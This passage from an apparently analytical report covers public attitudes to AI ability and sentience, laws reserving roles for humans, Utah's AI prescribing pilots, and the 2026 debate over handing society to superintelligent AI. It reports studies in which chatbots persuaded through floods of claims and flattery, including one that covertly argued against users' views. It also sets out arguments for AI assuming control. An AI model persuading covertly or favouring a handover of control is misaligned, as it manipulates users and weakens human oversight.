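The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05). Among participants the team contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

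An AI can persuade people without their choosing to defer to it. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after hearing dozens of claims from an AI may be weighing the claims without treating the AI as an authority. But if she can't check them, she is trusting the AI to have the facts right, even if she draws her own conclusion.

Chatbot users rarely start conversations about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group by 0.36 standard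 deviations, about ten times as much.

Many people never encountered the hidden arguments, so the weak effect does not show that people resisted them. Five weeks in, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The team then added economic news and suggested questions to every participant's version of the platform, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the topic. A chatbot's influence therefore depends heavily on what people ask it. A belief that morality belongs to humans could limit that influence, since a person who would never ask a chatbot about a moral question won't see its answer.

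### Autonomy, sentience and support for bans

People may see a machine as dangerous or deserving of care without thinking it is worth believing. Pauketat and colleagues separated two traits that stories about AI usually combine, autonomy (governing oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then answered questions about AI in general, including how harmful it was, whether it deserved respectful treatment, and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds.

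| Experiment | Trait described | Perceived harm | Moral concern for AI's treatment | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | Up (d = 0.28) | Up (d = 0.44) | No clear change |
| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | Up (d = 0.32) | Unclear (d = 0.24, p = .054) | Up (d = 0.30) |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | Up | Up | No clear change |
| 3 | Sentience | No clear change | Up | Down |
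| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | Up | Up | No clear change |
| 4 | Sentience | No clear change | Up | No clear change |

Autonomy and sentience both increased moral concern, and sentience increased it more in the two larger experiments, which varied both traits at once. Autonomy raised fear more consistently. The harm questions were about whether AI might hurt people, not whether it blurs the line between people and machines, so the result doesn't test whether people feel their distinctiveness is threatened. Still, if people mainly feared machines that encroach on feeling, the sentient Corion should have worried them at least as much as the autonomous one.

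Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no detectable effect in the last. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI after ChatGPT may have changed what the word "sentience" brings to mind. Autonomy never changed support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans more (r = .45 to .58). Fear may still affect policy views. The description of Corion increased perceived harm only slightly, so any resulting change in support for bans would have been even smaller, and the experiments would probably have missed it.

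### Too little reliance and too much

People may reject good help from a machine if they wrongly deny its ability, or accept bad help if they are too impressed by it. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) warns that too much trust can make people perform worse with a machine than either they or the machine would alone.

Reluctance to accept a machine's advice can do harm when a decision is hard. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports two experiments in which people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human. A model of their choices suggested that they wanted more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. In the second experiment, they also agreed with the AI less on difficult cases, where a good second opinion helps most. Such caution is sensible when nobody knows how good the adviser is, but it becomes harmful once the machine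 has proved better than the people it advises.

The opposite mistake is to take fluency for competence. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though flattery is no evidence that an answer is right. People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking were best at resisting persuasion, but for most participants the only reliable protection was learning the correct answer soon afterwards.

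In some fields, people can check a machine's work. Doctors can review its prescriptions, as they do in a pilot in Utah, and companies can compare a sales forecast with actual sales within months. But a person who takes a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with her sister may never learn what would have happened if she had ignored it. So people will find it hardest to discover that they have trusted a machine too much or too little in moral and personal matters, where they say they most want a human adviser.

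## Laws and institutional rules that reserve a place for humans

People can choose to ask a human for advice about a family quarrel, but they usually can't choose who decides on their loan, visa or insurance claim. Legislators and other institutions therefore have to settle where a person must be involved. Some of their rules depend on what a machine can do. An example would be a city licensing any taxi with a lower crash rate than human drivers. Other rules reserve a role for humans however capable machines become, such as the rule that only citizens can vote.

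A new machine ability can overturn a rule based on performance, but a rule that names humans stays in place unless it is repealed, for example by a legislature. Only a human could ever satisfy a rule of this second kind. That would be a serious fault in a definition of intelligence, but a voting law doesn't define intelligence. It assigns a role, and should be judged by whether there are good reasons to assign that role only to humans.

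### Reasons that do not depend on human superiority

One reason to reserve decisions for humans is accountability. A judge who takes a bribe can lose her post and go to prison, but it is unclear what punishing a program would mean. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) reviews research in which people who saw an AI as more of an agent felt less in control themselves, even when their control had not changed, and tended to shift blame onto the AI. This can happen whether or not the AI really is an agent. But accountability requires only that some human answer for the result, as a dog's owner answers for a bite, not that a human make every decision.

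Consent is a second reason for these rules. A patient may refuse an operation by even the best surgeon, because skill does not give a surgeon the right to operate. But by the same principle, a patient may agree to treatment by a machine.

Legitimacy depends on how someone came to hold a role. An elected mayor holds the office even if the losing candidate knows more about the town's drains. For the same reason, a machine's ability doesn't entitle it to such a role, although voters might one day choose to delegate something to it.

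A decision is contestable if the person affected can learn the reasons, reply to them and reach somebody with the power to change the outcome. Contestability is the weakest of the four reasons for insisting on a human, since a machine with more time for each appeal might handle it better than an overworked official. That machine would need to be different from the one that made the decision, or it might repeat the same mistake.

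### From data protection to therapy

In 1978 France forbade its courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. No computer of the time could judge people well, so the law was not a response to a machine's success. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, continues this tradition. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

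A lender could try to get round this by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an agency's automated score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Governments have since moved to loosen the rule. A British law of 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, but keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate contract decisions even where a person could have made them.

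In 2018, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the appeals court looked at what else the Act says about authors. They have lifespans, which determine how long copyright lasts, and heirs, who can inherit it. They also have nationalities and can sign documents. None of these criteria concerns the quality of the picture. The judges allowed that machines might someday respond to economic incentives, mentioning the android Data from *Star Trek*, but left that problem to Congress and the Copyright Office. The rule requires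 a human author, but one of its purposes is to give authors a reason to create, and whether that purpose applies to machines depends on whether they can respond to incentives.

*Thaler* didn't settle how much a human must contribute, because Thaler himself had disclaimed any contribution. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts does not by itself give a person enough control over the result to be its author, though people can claim what they add or arrange themselves. By contrast, a British act of 1988 gave copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, so the work can have an owner without a human artist.

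Several American states have gone beyond authorship and denied AI legal personhood altogether. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's statute bars AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects from becoming persons in the state. These laws are in force, but they imply little about intelligence, since corporations are legal persons and aren't considered intelligent in their own right. The best justification for the laws is accountability. If an AI could be a legal person, its owner might leave it to pay for the damage it caused, and it might have no assets.

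An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can decide who may own property or marry, but whether something feels pain is a question of fact that it can't settle by law. If an AI system did turn out to feel, the declaration would be false, whereas a ban on personhood alone could be criticized only on moral grounds. New York's highest court avoided this mistake in the case of Happy the elephant, when it accepted the evidence about her mind and still refused her a writ of habeas corpus.

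Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for most high-risk systems until as late as December 2027.

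Article 14 assigns oversight to humans and assumes they can do it. In 2022, Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Similarly, in research on persuasion, people arguing with a model that was always wrong noticed its errors mainly when somebody gave them the right answers. As machines improve, overseers may become less able to tell when to overrule a machine, even if they still have the legal power to do so.

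*Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, explains how the Catholic Church distinguishes humans from machines. It describes human intelligence as embodied, relational and open to truth, and treats AI as a product of that intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. It bases human dignity on people's creation in the image of God, and says that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements. On this view, neither dementia nor a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would lower a person's worth. The note also holds that only humans are moral agents, and repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine ever choose to take a human life.

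For believers, no laboratory discovery could disprove the claim about dignity. The description of intelligence is more vulnerable because "embodied" could come to fit a robot, and anyone who defended the Church's position on that ground alone would then need another. Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, told the cardinals two days later that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In a January 2026 message, he wrote about preserving human faces and voices and expressed concern about machines that simulate friendship and empathy.

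In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy with clients or making therapeutic decisions on its own. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The law exempts religious counselling and peer support, so it reserves a licensed occupation for humans, not emotional support in general. Its supporters mainly argued that chatbots give dangerous advice, which is a claim about performance. If chatbots became safer than therapists, the ban would remain but that argument would no longer support it, and its defenders would need to say whether they had another reason. Utah, in the same year, regulated mental-health chatbots instead of banning them, and required them to disclose that they are AI.

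### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has also been the state most willing to let a machine take over part of a licensed job. Its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, the year it banned AI personhood. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to temporarily relax particular rules for one company. This is consistent with the ban, because a machine can write prescriptions without being a legal person.

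Utah began with prescription refills. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes an agreement that lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, with a clinician overseeing the first 250 refills. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said that doctors regard the lines around who does what in medicine as "kind of sacred", and added that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

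In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory. To reassure the members, the department listed things the AI was strictly forbidden to do, including starting a new prescription. Less than six months later, the state allowed another company's AI to start new prescriptions.

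The second company, Nolla Health, announced its pilot on 5 October. Adults in Utah answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI can then prescribe a topical treatment for acne. It chooses from preapproved options and does not handle oral drugs or severe cases. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages as the company described them:

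| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the first stage needs only one physician, and the later reviews are daily, then weekly. If the company keeps to its minimum periods, the third stage can't begin before 28 December. The pilot ends in October 2027.

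Unlike the Illinois law, this rule states in advance the conditions under which it would no longer apply. That makes it easy to check, but the thresholds are less demanding than they look. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, a group of 500 would still have about a 61 percent chance of having none (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Such a test may be tolerable for acne creams, which the company chose because they are low-risk, but it would be a poor one for a heart drug.

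The agreement threshold measures how often the AI agrees with doctors, not how well its patients do. An AI that chose better creams than physicians would fail if it differed from them in more than 5 percent of cases. Doctors also disagree with one another, and early figures that Utah presented on the refill pilot make a fairer comparison by taking this into account. Reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

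Utah lets physicians gradually withdraw from the decision, but humans remain answerable for it at every stage through the company, Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It is uncertain whether Utah had the power to make even this arrangement. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needed federal permission.

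### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing about whether superintelligent systems should one day run much of society, which supporters and critics call a handover. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that it would happen. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people shared this consensus because they thought the handover was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily OpenAI's.

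The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), would rather let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Because this objection is about legitimacy and consent, it would apply even if the AI governed very well.

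Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By Mills's account, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

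Anthropic's rivals had already defended human control, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that if curing cancer meant losing all agency and control, that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

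Amodei replied to Axios the same day, writing that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he opposed handing government over to AI but had mixed views on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought giving AI more freedom would often save lives. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. Axios told Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that it stood by its story.

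The denial and the report can both be true, because Amodei was describing his own view and Axios's sources were describing a view among the staff. Later writers disagree about how far to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

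Amodei's distinction amounts to reserving government for humans and assigning everything else by performance. That division is sensible, but many decisions fall between the two. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Doing this well would be a technical task, but deciding who gets resources would also be a large part of governing.

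On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal would restrict a machine's ability, whereas most of the rules above restrict its role. It resembles Utah's rule because the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

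OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is an awkward way to compare machines with people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models beat humans at predicting the next word, yet those models posed no threat to anyone's control. This is probably why the post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what the models do. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the critics has a stable alternative to a handover, apart from not building superintelligence.

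### Loh's argument that humans must steer

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Carnegie Mellon mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) makes an argument for human control that Loh thinks applies to every profession. The paper was written in September, after some economists had told mathematicians to adapt to AI and give up control of their field. Loh starts from the axiom "We (humans) should help humanity flourish" and observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. Loh infers that if AI became more capable than people and took charge, people could not expect to get control back. Loh therefore concludes that humans must stay in control, with an expert at each point where an AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water. Loh expects this to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them, which would force AI development to slow down.

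The observation is true but weak. It would count as a record only if some species could have handed over control and declined, and other animals have never considered the question. No species has knowingly handed control to a *more* capable one either, so the same history could equally be used to argue that a handover will never happen. AI also differs from species that evolved to compete for food and territory because its makers choose what to train it for, though they may fail to get what they intended.

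More capable people often defer to less capable ones. Civil servants carry out the orders of ministers who know far less than they do, generals obey civilians, and a regent who has ruled well for ten years gives up power to an eighteen-year-old king. These examples count against any general law that control goes to the most capable. But they help Loh's conclusion, because they show that a less capable party can stay in charge when institutions support it. If there were such a law, humans could not stay in control once machines surpassed them, even if they ought to.

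The conclusion needs a more modest premise, that a handover might be irreversible. Someone who can't undo a decision should be slow to make it, even if the chance of a bad outcome is fairly small. This premise supports delay and careful testing, but not permanent human control. A supporter of handover could also accept Loh's axiom and reply that humanity would flourish most under a wiser ruler. Loh would then have to say that governing ourselves is part of flourishing, which is a claim about what people value and does not depend on the history of species.

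## Forecasting reactions to the next AI milestones

Claims of human uniqueness have a more useful history for forecasting than Po-Shen Loh's species do, because findings have seemed to contradict them at least a dozen times. The table gives this report's own coding of twelve of these episodes. Years are counted from when the finding became known, and the "specialists" column shows how many passed before leading researchers accepted that nonhumans had the trait.

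| Trait and counterexample | First response | Later response | Specialists | Public | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacking an intermaxillary bone; human skulls, 1784 | Dismissal | Acceptance | 4 | ? | None |
| Special brain parts; apes, 1860 | Dismissal | Redefinition | 6 | ? | None |
| Arithmetic; Clever Hans, 1904 | Acceptance | Dismissal | Rejected | 0, wrongly | None |
| Toolmaking; chimpanzees, 1963 | Dismissal | Redefinition | 6 | ? | 34 |
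| Culture; chimpanzees, 1963 | Dismissal | Acceptance, then replacement | 36 | ? | 34 |
| Sentences; signing apes, about 1970 | Acceptance | Dismissal | Rejected | ? | None |
| Recursion; starlings, 2006 | Dismissal | Disputed | Open | ? | None |
| Rational belief revision; chimpanzees, 2025 | Acceptance | Replacement | 0 | ? | None |
| Championship chess; Deep Blue, 1997 | Replacement | Acceptance of the skill | 0 | ? | None |
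| Championship Go; AlphaGo, 2016 | Acceptance | Acceptance | 0 | 0 in Korea | None |
| Understanding conversation; GPT-4.5, 2025 | Dismissal | Disputed | Open | Open | None |
| Proving major theorems; several models, 2026 | Acceptance | Redefinition | 0 | ? | None |

The public column is nearly empty because hardly anyone asked the public at the time. Even the Korean entry is based on 22 interviews.

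Specialists first dismissed the evidence in six of the twelve cases and accepted it in five. Redefinition was never the leading first response; it came later, once the finding had become hard to deny. Specialists eventually granted the trait in eight of the twelve cases. This took a median of six years in the five cases about animals and anatomy, and less than a year in each of the three about machines. A protective law followed only the two chimpanzee findings of 1963, and both entries refer to the same British policy.

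### What twelve cases can't tell us

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened so far. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), on the assumption that every possible success rate was equally likely beforehand. For specialists granting the trait in the next case, the rule gives

(8 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 9/14 ≈ 0.64

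On the same assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between 43 and 83 percent. From this record, we can't tell whether specialists give in less than half the time or more than four times in five. The four machine cases alone give an estimate of 4/6, or 67 percent, with a 90 percent range of 34 to 92 percent.

Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. Jane Goodall's 1963 article supplied two of the cases, and many of the people who reacted to AlphaGo had already lived through Deep Blue.

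The estimate also depends on how the cases are coded. Chess counts as accepted here because everyone agreed that Deep Blue could beat the world champion. If the trait is instead thought, which Douglas Hofstadter used to believe chess required, chess and Go no longer count and the total falls from eight to six. If conversation counts as a skill, like chess, the total rises to nine. Laplace's rule gives 50 percent for a total of six and 71 percent for a total of nine.

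Selection bias is a worse problem. Historians record a claim of human uniqueness when something seems to break it, so the table has no row for the claim that only humans write down their laws. This makes uniqueness claims look more fragile than they are. The table also leaves out cases where people quietly accepted that a claim had failed, which makes people look more stubborn than they are. These errors don't cancel out, because the first concerns how often claims fail and the second concerns how people behave when they do.

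The sceptics were also right about Clever Hans, and they had the stronger argument about Nim's sentences. A forecaster who assumed that doubters always lose would therefore have been wrong in two of the ten settled cases.

### From animals to machines

Unlike the chimpanzees Goodall studied, a chatbot can argue its own case, which should make people quicker to credit it with abilities, and perhaps with feelings. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The experts said the public might believe such systems exist partly because machines, unlike animals, can use human language.

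Language is weak evidence of feeling, however. Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it* describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient after it told him it sometimes felt happy or sad. When the researcher Janelle Shane interviewed another model, GPT-3, about being a squirrel, it was just as enthusiastic about running, jumping and eating.

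Unlike Goodall's chimpanzees, AI systems are commercial products. The companies that sell them nearly always gain when customers believe in the systems' abilities, which pushes towards acceptance. It is less clear whether companies gain when people think the systems are conscious. Anthropic's CEO has suggested that its model may be, according to The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust*. But some of Caviola and Saad's experts expected companies to train their systems not to claim experiences, for fear of regulation and a public backlash.

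Usefulness has a similarly divided effect. People who rely on a machine every day have a reason to admit that it works, but also a reason not to conclude that they owe it anything. Meat-eaters face the same conflict over pigs. Machines, unlike chimpanzees, can also compete with people for jobs, which pushes people towards dismissing the machines and passing laws to restrict them.

Machines also improve within months, so any dismissal based on what they can't do becomes outdated sooner, as Bruce Schneier and Kasra Rafi discovered in the autumn of 2026. Because legislatures haven't become any faster, lawmakers will more often write rules about machines that have already been superseded.

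The last difference is ancestry. In *AI Consciousness and the Animal Analogy*, an essay written with ChatGPT, Visser argues from this difference that we can learn nothing about conscious machines from the animal record. When a dog yelps, we infer pain from the sound and from knowing that its nervous system resembles ours and that both evolved from a common source. With a language model, we have only the expression of pain, which the model learned from people.

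This is the strongest objection to using the animal record, and it holds for consciousness. Half of the criteria that Jonathan Birch's team applied to crabs and octopuses concerned the nervous system, and none of those carries over to a computer in any obvious way. But the objection does not apply to abilities. Researchers watched what chimpanzees did and accepted, without examining their neurons, that they make tools and revise their beliefs. The record is therefore a fair guide to how people will react when a machine does something new, though a poor one to whether they will think it has feelings.

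### A fourth decentering

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argue that AI is ending the assumption that human intelligence is uniquely superior. They compare this to how Copernicus moved humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin moved them from the top of creation, and Freud removed the conscious self from control of the mind. They expect a familiar sequence of denial, ridicule or selective acceptance, followed by gradual integration, but think this shift will feel more immediate than the earlier ones because people encounter AI daily in ordinary software.

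As a forecasting tool, the series has a more severe form of the table's selection problem. Freud drew up the original list in 1917 and included only revolutions he believed had succeeded. The third was his own theory, much of which psychologists have since rejected.

In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the earth moves. The most famous act of resistance to it, the Inquisition's trial of Galileo, came ninety years later, in 1633, so opposition to an idea doesn't always fade steadily after it is announced. When people did accept that the earth moves, most of them went on thinking that humans matter more than anything else on it. If AI follows the same course, people will come to accept that machines are more intelligent than they are, and will base human importance on something else.

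### Published forecasts and polls

Experts have tended to predict later dates for AI milestones than the actual ones. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2018 gave a median date of 2061 for human-level AI, and those surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. The review leaves open whether the researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of placing such systems 15 to 25 years away.

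In November 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that their median expert saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or giving substantial help, by 2040. If the chance had been the same every year, that would have meant about 6 percent in the first year:

1 − (1 − 0.60)^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

AI then solved two of them in about a year. One surprise isn't enough to show that 6 percent was a bad estimate, but this panel has had other surprises. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure soon after the survey closed, though that took only five correct answers out of 15.

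Forecasts of how people will react are much scarcer than these forecasts about machines. The median forecast among the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed was that 60 percent of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one exists. The experts also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much such minds could suffer or benefit, and to show only limited support for giving them full civil rights.

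So far, opinion has not moved in that direction. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports five national surveys of American adults, the latest with 1,344 people in November 2026.

| View | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Sentient AI would deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | 51% |

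The first row matters most for forecasting. In 2021 most people had never used a capable chatbot, and by November 2026 a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Over those five years, belief in machine sentience did not change by more than the margin of error. More people credited AI with emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but the share had fallen back by 2026. Large gains in machines' abilities have apparently not persuaded more people that machines feel.

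*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers in 2024. Their median estimates were a 1 percent chance that some AI already had subjective experience, a 25 percent chance that one would by 2034, and a 70 percent chance by 2100. The public's forecasts did not differ significantly from theirs.

In 2026, 69 percent of the Sentience Institute's respondents supported a ban on creating sentient AI, and 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) also reports that more than 82 percent thought sentient machines would be harmful, up from 69 percent in 2021, and that 31 percent supported legal rights for AI. Gault also claims that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it. The surveys can't show that, because each wave sampled different people and attitudes may have worsened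 for other reasons, such as news about layoffs.

Use of AI has grown alongside worry about it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65 percent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. In the same poll, 64 percent agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 39 percent of users said they were becoming too dependent on it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards. Yet *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

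Forecasts may also need to treat political groups separately. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

### Four conditional forecasts

Even Alan Turing was only half right about how people would talk about thinking machines by 2000. The probabilities below are this report's rough estimates as of December 2026. The last column is conditional on the milestone having happened.

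| Milestone | Chance | Expected response | Chance if the milestone happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, an AI system chooses a question in an experimental science and makes a finding that an independent laboratory reproduces, with nobody directing the work | 70% | Within a year, most specialists who comment credit the machine with the discovery | 80% |
| By the end of 2029, a large randomised trial finds that an AI's patients do at least as well as doctors' patients | 50% | Within two years, another American state lets an AI prescribe under staged oversight | 75% |
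| By the end of 2030, most Americans would rather take advice on a moral dilemma from an AI than from a human expert, before reading either | 20% | Most still say that a person must make the final decision | 80% |
| By the end of 2030, half of Americans think that some existing AI is sentient | 5% | Most still want AI to be subservient to humans | 70% |

**Research without people.** The 80 percent estimate starts from the 64 percent given by Laplace's rule. It is higher because specialists have quickly accepted machines' successes when they could check them, and this milestone requires a second laboratory to check the result. It stops at 80 because people can credit a discovery to whoever built or started the machine, as the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system shows. Specialists who accept the discovery will probably say that humans are still distinctive in deciding which questions are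 worth asking, or in answering for the consequences.

Scientists would trust such systems field by field, depending on how easily they can repeat the work. They would grow deferential fastest in fields where checking is slow, although deference is most dangerous there. The law on authorship and inventorship would hardly change, because it doesn't depend on ability. This forecast would look wrong if, a year after the finding had held up, most specialists still called it a human discovery even though the records showed no human guidance.

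**An AI doctor.** If a trial of an AI doctor went well, other states would have a reason to copy Utah's staged pilot. The history of animal law suggests they would begin where they would give up least, with minor complaints and places short of doctors. Patients who heard about the trial would probably trust the machine more, but most would still want to be able to reach a person. Medical associations would then talk less about safety and more about accountability and human contact.

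The forecast would be less credible if states refused any such scheme despite the trial, or if several dropped medical oversight within a year. Refusal would mean that professional resistance matters more than the record suggests, and dropping oversight would mean that cost savings do.

**Moral advice.** Moral advice no longer sets humans apart when people don't know who gave it. In a pilot by Meincke and colleagues that hid the sources, 57 percent of choices favoured GPT-4 over a well-known newspaper ethicist. A small panel of scholars and clergy chose the machine 55.5 percent of the time, but with so few people that could easily be chance. Before reading any advice, however, 73 percent wanted a human adviser. That share would have to fall below half for the line to disappear when people know the source.

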